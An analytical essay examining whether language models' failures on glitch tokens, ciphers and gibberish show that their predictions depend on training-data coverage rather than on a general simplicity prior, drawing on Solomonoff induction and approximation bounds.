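
GPT-J copied strings of random letters and digits but failed on most glitch tokens, and GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers well only when people commonly use the shift. Results like these suggest an argument about the source of a model's predictions. It has four premises:

1. The input lies outside the coverage of the training data.
2. On such an input, the output shows what the learner would predict without data.
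3. A learner with a general simplicity prior would respond sensibly.
4. The model does not respond sensibly.

If all four hold, the model has no general simplicity prior, and its good predictions elsewhere rest on coverage.

Writers on glitch tokens have defended parts of this argument. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the tokens played almost no part in training, so the model "doesn't know what to do" with them. They made no claim about simplicity. Janus and JDP went further by guessing that an untrained vector keeps its random starting value. If so, an odd reply would reveal something the network had before training. Wan and Mei hold the opposing view that training approximates Solomonoff's prior, and use this to explain why language models generalise to unseen sequences.

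### Undertrained tokens are not unseen

LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), the forum's index of posts on the subject, defines a glitch token as one that causes anomalous output. This definition doesn't depend on how often the token appeared in training, and some tokens that fit it, such as " Dragonbound", apparently did appear.

Training lowers a token's score as a possible prediction even when the token never occurs in the data, so the model's failure to write it is learned from that data.

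Zenil and colleagues describe the general effect of selecting training data. If developers keep each text $x$ with a weight $w(x)$, the loss is lowest for a model that reproduces

$$P_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,P(x)}{Z_w}$$

where $P$ is the original distribution of texts and $Z_w$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Leaving out the pages of r/counting sets $w$ to zero for those pages. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" occurs nowhere else, the best predictor of the remaining text gives it a probability of zero, and a model that never writes it is doing what its loss rewards.

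A defender of the argument can reply that, in a model with separate tables, the pressure against writing a token affects only its output vector, and training never determines how the layers should read it. A fair test would therefore require the model to read the token without writing it. The question about "fortawesome" does this, and the model got it wrong only when the name was encoded as one glitch token. The pressure against writing that token can't explain the error, because a correct description didn't require writing it.

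The premise about coverage therefore holds when the input contains a token that never occurred in training. It holds less clearly for gibberish and long repetitions, which consist of familiar tokens. It fails for a base model given an empty prompt, because pretraining covers that case well.

### Trained layers and an untrained vector

Even if a token never occurred in training and its input vector is still close to its random starting value, the model's reply to it would depend heavily on data, because training has shaped every layer that processes the vector.

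The recorded replies contain much that the models learned in training. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " strutConnector", it invented spellings such as "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" and "C-A-T-O-N-E-Y". The hyphens follow a familiar format, most of the spellings are pronounceable, and all four on record begin with C-A-T. In response to other tokens, it wrote that the user was not authorised to access the information, a message found on many websites. An untrained network would spread its probability roughly evenly over some 50,000 tokens, giving each about 0.002%. Code-davinci-002 assigned 32.74% to the token that begins "distribute", about 16,000 times that share.

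The defender can say that "without data" means without data about this token. The ideal learner in the copying example also had plenty of data about other symbols, and it copied the new one. If the network and the ideal learner have the same background knowledge, the comparison between them is fair.

One difference remains. The ideal learner can tell that a symbol is new, while the network receives a vector with nothing to mark it as meaningless. Let $v$ be the untrained vector and $p(v)$ the distribution from which the developers drew its starting value. With the rest of the network fixed, the prediction that reflects having no data about the token is the average

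$$\bar{p}(a \mid x) = \int p_\theta(a \mid x, v)\,p(v)\,dv$$

over all the vectors the token might have received. A single trained model gives the prediction for only one $v$. If one starting vector leads to "distribute" and another to "banana", neither word is what the learner would predict in general.

Watkins came close to estimating this average when he placed random vectors in GPT-J's input and asked the model to define them. He did not draw the vectors from the starting distribution, but the vague, recurring definitions suggest that the average contains a default prediction that depends on the prompt. Such a default is better evidence than any single striking reply of what a model does without information about a token.

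### What a simplicity prior would predict

A simplicity prior does not lead to a sensible reply for every input. Solomonoff's predictor would continue random tokens with more random tokens. An ideal predictor of human text might sometimes do the same, because people post encoded files and corrupted pages that contain many lines of gibberish in a row. A model that answers gibberish with gibberish may therefore be predicting well. If a chat model instead says that the question makes no sense, its later training explains that sensible reply better than a preference for short programs does.

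The argument can avoid this problem by using only inputs for which a simplicity prior makes a definite prediction. A model with such a prior should copy a quoted new token and continue a long repetition with growing confidence. Language models have failed on both kinds of input, so the premise is safest for these cases.

Even with a definite ideal answer, a network that approximates the ideal predictor very closely can still get it wrong. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove this for mixtures of the kind Solomonoff proposed. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ the network. Suppose that, on sequences drawn from the mixture, the network's total loss exceeds the ideal by at most $\eta$ bits on average:

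$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) \le \eta$$

The proof uses sequences of 0s and 1s. It takes an opening that the mixture produces with a tiny probability $q$ and replaces the network's next $N$ predictions after that opening, along one particular continuation, with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of log loss, and only when the opening occurs. The expected log loss therefore rises by at most $qN$, so $N$ can be as large as $\eta/q$ without breaking the limit.

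If an opening has a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $\eta$ is one hundredth of a bit, the network could answer at random 10,485 times in a row without exceeding the limit on total loss. A particular string of ten random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary has a probability of about one in $10^{47}$, so the limit allows practically any behaviour after such a string. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, then checked them. This step is short enough for readers to check themselves.

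The approximation adds little error on average. If we draw sources according to their weights in the mixture, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most about $0.69\,\eta$. For a single source of weight $w$, the excess can be on the order of $\eta/w$, which grows as $w$ shrinks. A language model could therefore approximate a simplicity prior well on typical text and still reply bizarrely to a glitch token.

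Much of the argument's conclusion still holds under this defence of the simplicity prior. The defence allows for failures on inputs that are rare in the training distribution, so a network of this kind could be relied on to follow simple explanations only where it had coverage. Li and Teng's own remedy is to increase coverage. Raising a family of tasks from a millionth of the training distribution to 1% reduces a term in the bound on its excess error from $1{,}000{,}000\,\eta$ to $100\,\eta$. But the theorem proves only that such bad approximations exist, not that training tends to produce them.

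### Simple on which machine?

A simplicity prior's predictions can change with the universal machine, and the invariance theorem limits this less than it may seem to. Sterkenburg explains that the complexity per symbol of a growing string converges to the same value on any two fixed machines, but that for any fixed string we can find two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. The second case applies to prompts, which are fixed and usually short strings.

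Sterkenburg also points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior on some machine. Practical approximations limit the length and running time of the programs they include, and one can build a universal machine that, within those limits, emulates only the predictor in question. On such a machine, the simplicity prior predicts "distribute" as the reply to " SolidGoldMagikarp". So the claim that a simplicity prior would respond sensibly has no definite truth value until someone specifies a machine.

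Li and Teng calculate how much a mismatch between machines could cost. Suppose a network approximates the prior for one machine and we judge it by the prior for another, and let $c$ be the greatest difference between the two machines' program lengths. The bound on the average excess error is then of the order of

$$c + 4^{c}\,\eta$$

If $c$ is only 10 bits, $4^c$ is about a million. Simulating one realistic computer on another takes far more than 10 bits, so the bound allows large errors.

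The best reply is to exclude machines designed to produce the answer. In the copying example, failing on 100 particular symbols is simple only on a machine with most of the list built in, and someone who chose a machine before the tokenizer existed could hardly have built in the right list. An exception for one symbol, however, adds so little complexity that an unintended difference between machines could cancel it. The objection is therefore weak against a systematic failure on a whole class of tokens, but it undermines conclusions drawn from a single odd output.

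Zenil and colleagues defend the use of explicit machines on similar grounds. They cite studies that estimated complexity on several kinds of small universal machine and found broadly stable rankings. They also argue that measuring simplicity with an ordinary compression program doesn't avoid the choice of machine, because the compressor has its own descriptive language, which is harder to examine. Sterkenburg would allow that there may be good arguments for a "most natural" machine. He objects that they would be arguments for a particular inductive bias, and a universal prior was appealing because it seemed to make such a choice unnecessary.

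### Unfamiliar inputs that models handle well

Catalogues of strange replies exaggerate how often models fail. The problem tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found made up only 0.7% of the vocabulary. That figure doesn't show whether models can predict well without data coverage, because the great majority of the other tokens were common in training. Better evidence that they can comes from inputs that were new as a whole, such as the random strings that GPT-J copied and the optimised gibberish from which other models answered questions.

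Someone who thinks predictions rest on data coverage can reply that all these inputs consist of familiar tokens or divide into familiar steps, so success and failure still depend on coverage. This reply risks being circular, because one can nearly always choose a measure of distance from the training data that makes a successful case look covered. To avoid this, researchers have to measure coverage without looking at the model's answers.

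*Why Larger Models Learn More*, which used invented tasks, and a study of token counts for OLMo both found that frequency in the training data matters. But coverage isn't the only factor, since the larger Llama 3.1 model failed on thousands fewer tokens than the smaller one after learning from much the same text.

The argument's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premises. Even if a model has no general simplicity prior, its good predictions could come from its architecture rather than from data coverage. The small transformer in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* made the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s equal after prompts that could never occur in its training distribution, but it could not keep the number of *a*'s even, which takes less memory. Neither coverage of those prompts nor a preference for short programs predicts that result.

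### The mirror argument

An argument of the same form, based on successes on unfamiliar inputs, leads to the opposite conclusion. A puzzle written in random tokens resembles nothing in the training data, so the data don't determine its answer. A learner with a simplicity prior would find the short rule and answer correctly. The model answers correctly, so by this argument it has a simplicity prior.

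This inference is weaker than the original one because success can have many causes. Suppose a model with a simplicity prior would solve such a puzzle 95% of the time, and a model that had learned to continue patterns from human text would solve it 90% of the time. A solved puzzle then favours the simplicity prior by only 1.06 to 1, while a failure favours the learned skill by 2 to 1. These numbers are made up, but the two explanations predict similar successes because most patterns that people write are simple.

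Wan and Mei give the most ambitious version of the mirror argument. They rely on a convergence theorem for Solomonoff's predictor $M$, which applies when a computable source $\mu$ produces the bits:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{x_{1:t}} \mu(x_{1:t})\,\big(M(0 \mid x_{1:t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{1:t})\big)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source and $c$ is a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most about 347 plus $c$. Because the total error stays finite however long the sequence gets, the predictions must converge to the source's true probabilities.

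The sum weights each error by $\mu(x_{1:t})$, the probability that the source produces that prompt. A prompt that the source would never produce has a weight of zero, so the theorem sets no limit on the error there. The "unseen sequences" this guarantee covers are new samples from the same source, such as a new English sentence. A theorem of this kind cannot show that a model will respond sensibly to a string no writer would produce, even if the model matched Solomonoff's predictor perfectly on everything writers do produce.

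The premise that the input lies outside coverage is also doubtful here, because human text is full of series in which the same positions hold matching items. The best reply to this objection uses networks that never read human text. Transformers trained on artificial languages still followed some rules after prompts with a probability of exactly zero, and the untrained GPT models that Goldblum and colleagues tested already assigned higher probability to simple number sequences.

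It is unclear whether this preference has anything to do with Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg discusses a similar study of fully connected networks with random weights, which computed functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Simple functions were exponentially more probable, with simplicity measured by a standard compression algorithm. He accepts that the result may be significant, but sees no reason to treat this measure of simplicity as a stand-in for a universal one.

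His reason is that any predictor $P$ defines a code in which a string $x$ takes about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, so every predictor gives higher probability to strings that are shorter in its own code. In code-davinci-002's code, "dist" takes only 1.6 bits after a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", so by this measure the bizarre reply is one of the simplest available. The claim that a model prefers simplicity is trivial unless the researcher fixes the measure of simplicity in advance. Goldblum and colleagues did this with their language of arithmetic expressions, so their evidence is better than the observation that a model compresses well.

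A method can compress data well without being able to find the rule that produced it. In experiments by Zenil and colleagues, context-tree weighting, a statistical method that looks only at the last few symbols, predicted the next bit much better than a transformer did. But it was no better than the transformer at extending sequences beyond the observed range or at recovering the program that had generated them.

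Sterkenburg also questions the role of simplicity in Solomonoff's guarantee. The guarantee depends on the mixture giving every possible source some positive weight. Other positive weights would also make the predictions converge, though the error bound would change. So even if a model matched Solomonoff's predictor, its long-run reliability would not be evidence that a preference for short programs had made it reliable.

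Zenil and colleagues propose a more discriminating experiment, which would compare sequences that have similar symbol frequencies, local repetition and compressed size but whose shortest programs differ in length. A model with a simplicity prior should do better on the sequences with shorter programs, while a model that uses only the visible statistics should do equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues' ciphers already provide a related test, and GPT-4's failures on rare shifts count against the mirror argument in the case of models that answer directly.

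### The alien-mind reading

In a later review of Rumbelow and Watkins's post on LessWrong, a forum member argued that models' replies to glitch tokens show how alien these systems can be on inputs unlike their training data. People who see an unfamiliar symbol don't usually respond by spelling out a complaint about madness. A model's fluency in ordinary use makes it easy to think of it as human, and on this reading a glitch token interrupts that impression.

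The usual reply is that a token has no parts for the model to inspect. A person can copy an unknown character stroke by stroke, but the network receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single vector with no letters in it. When such a string is split into familiar pieces, models usually copy it much as a person would, so the difference between the person and the model lies largely in the input each receives.

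The reviewer anticipated this reply and pointed to people born blind or deaf who later gained sight or hearing and did not start producing such sentences. But those people could tell that the sensation was new, and could ask about it or stay silent. A language model must assign probability to some token at every step, and its training included no examples of how to treat a meaningless vector. A closer comparison is a clerk who receives a code number missing from the code book and must still write down a word. Many of the recorded replies, such as "I can't hear you", are close to what a person in that position might say.

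The reviewer also warned that an explanation found afterwards can make a bizarre result look obvious. This is reasonable, since nobody could have derived "distribute" from the account of undertrained vectors. But that account does predict where failures will occur, as Land and Bartolo showed by searching for undertrained tokens.

It is still strange that the replies rarely show any sign of a problem. This is partly because people read sampled text instead of probabilities. Code-davinci-002's probabilities were split almost evenly between "disperse" and "distribute", a visible sign of uncertainty. Instruction training removed the split, so neither text-davinci-003's reply nor its probabilities showed that the token was unfamiliar.
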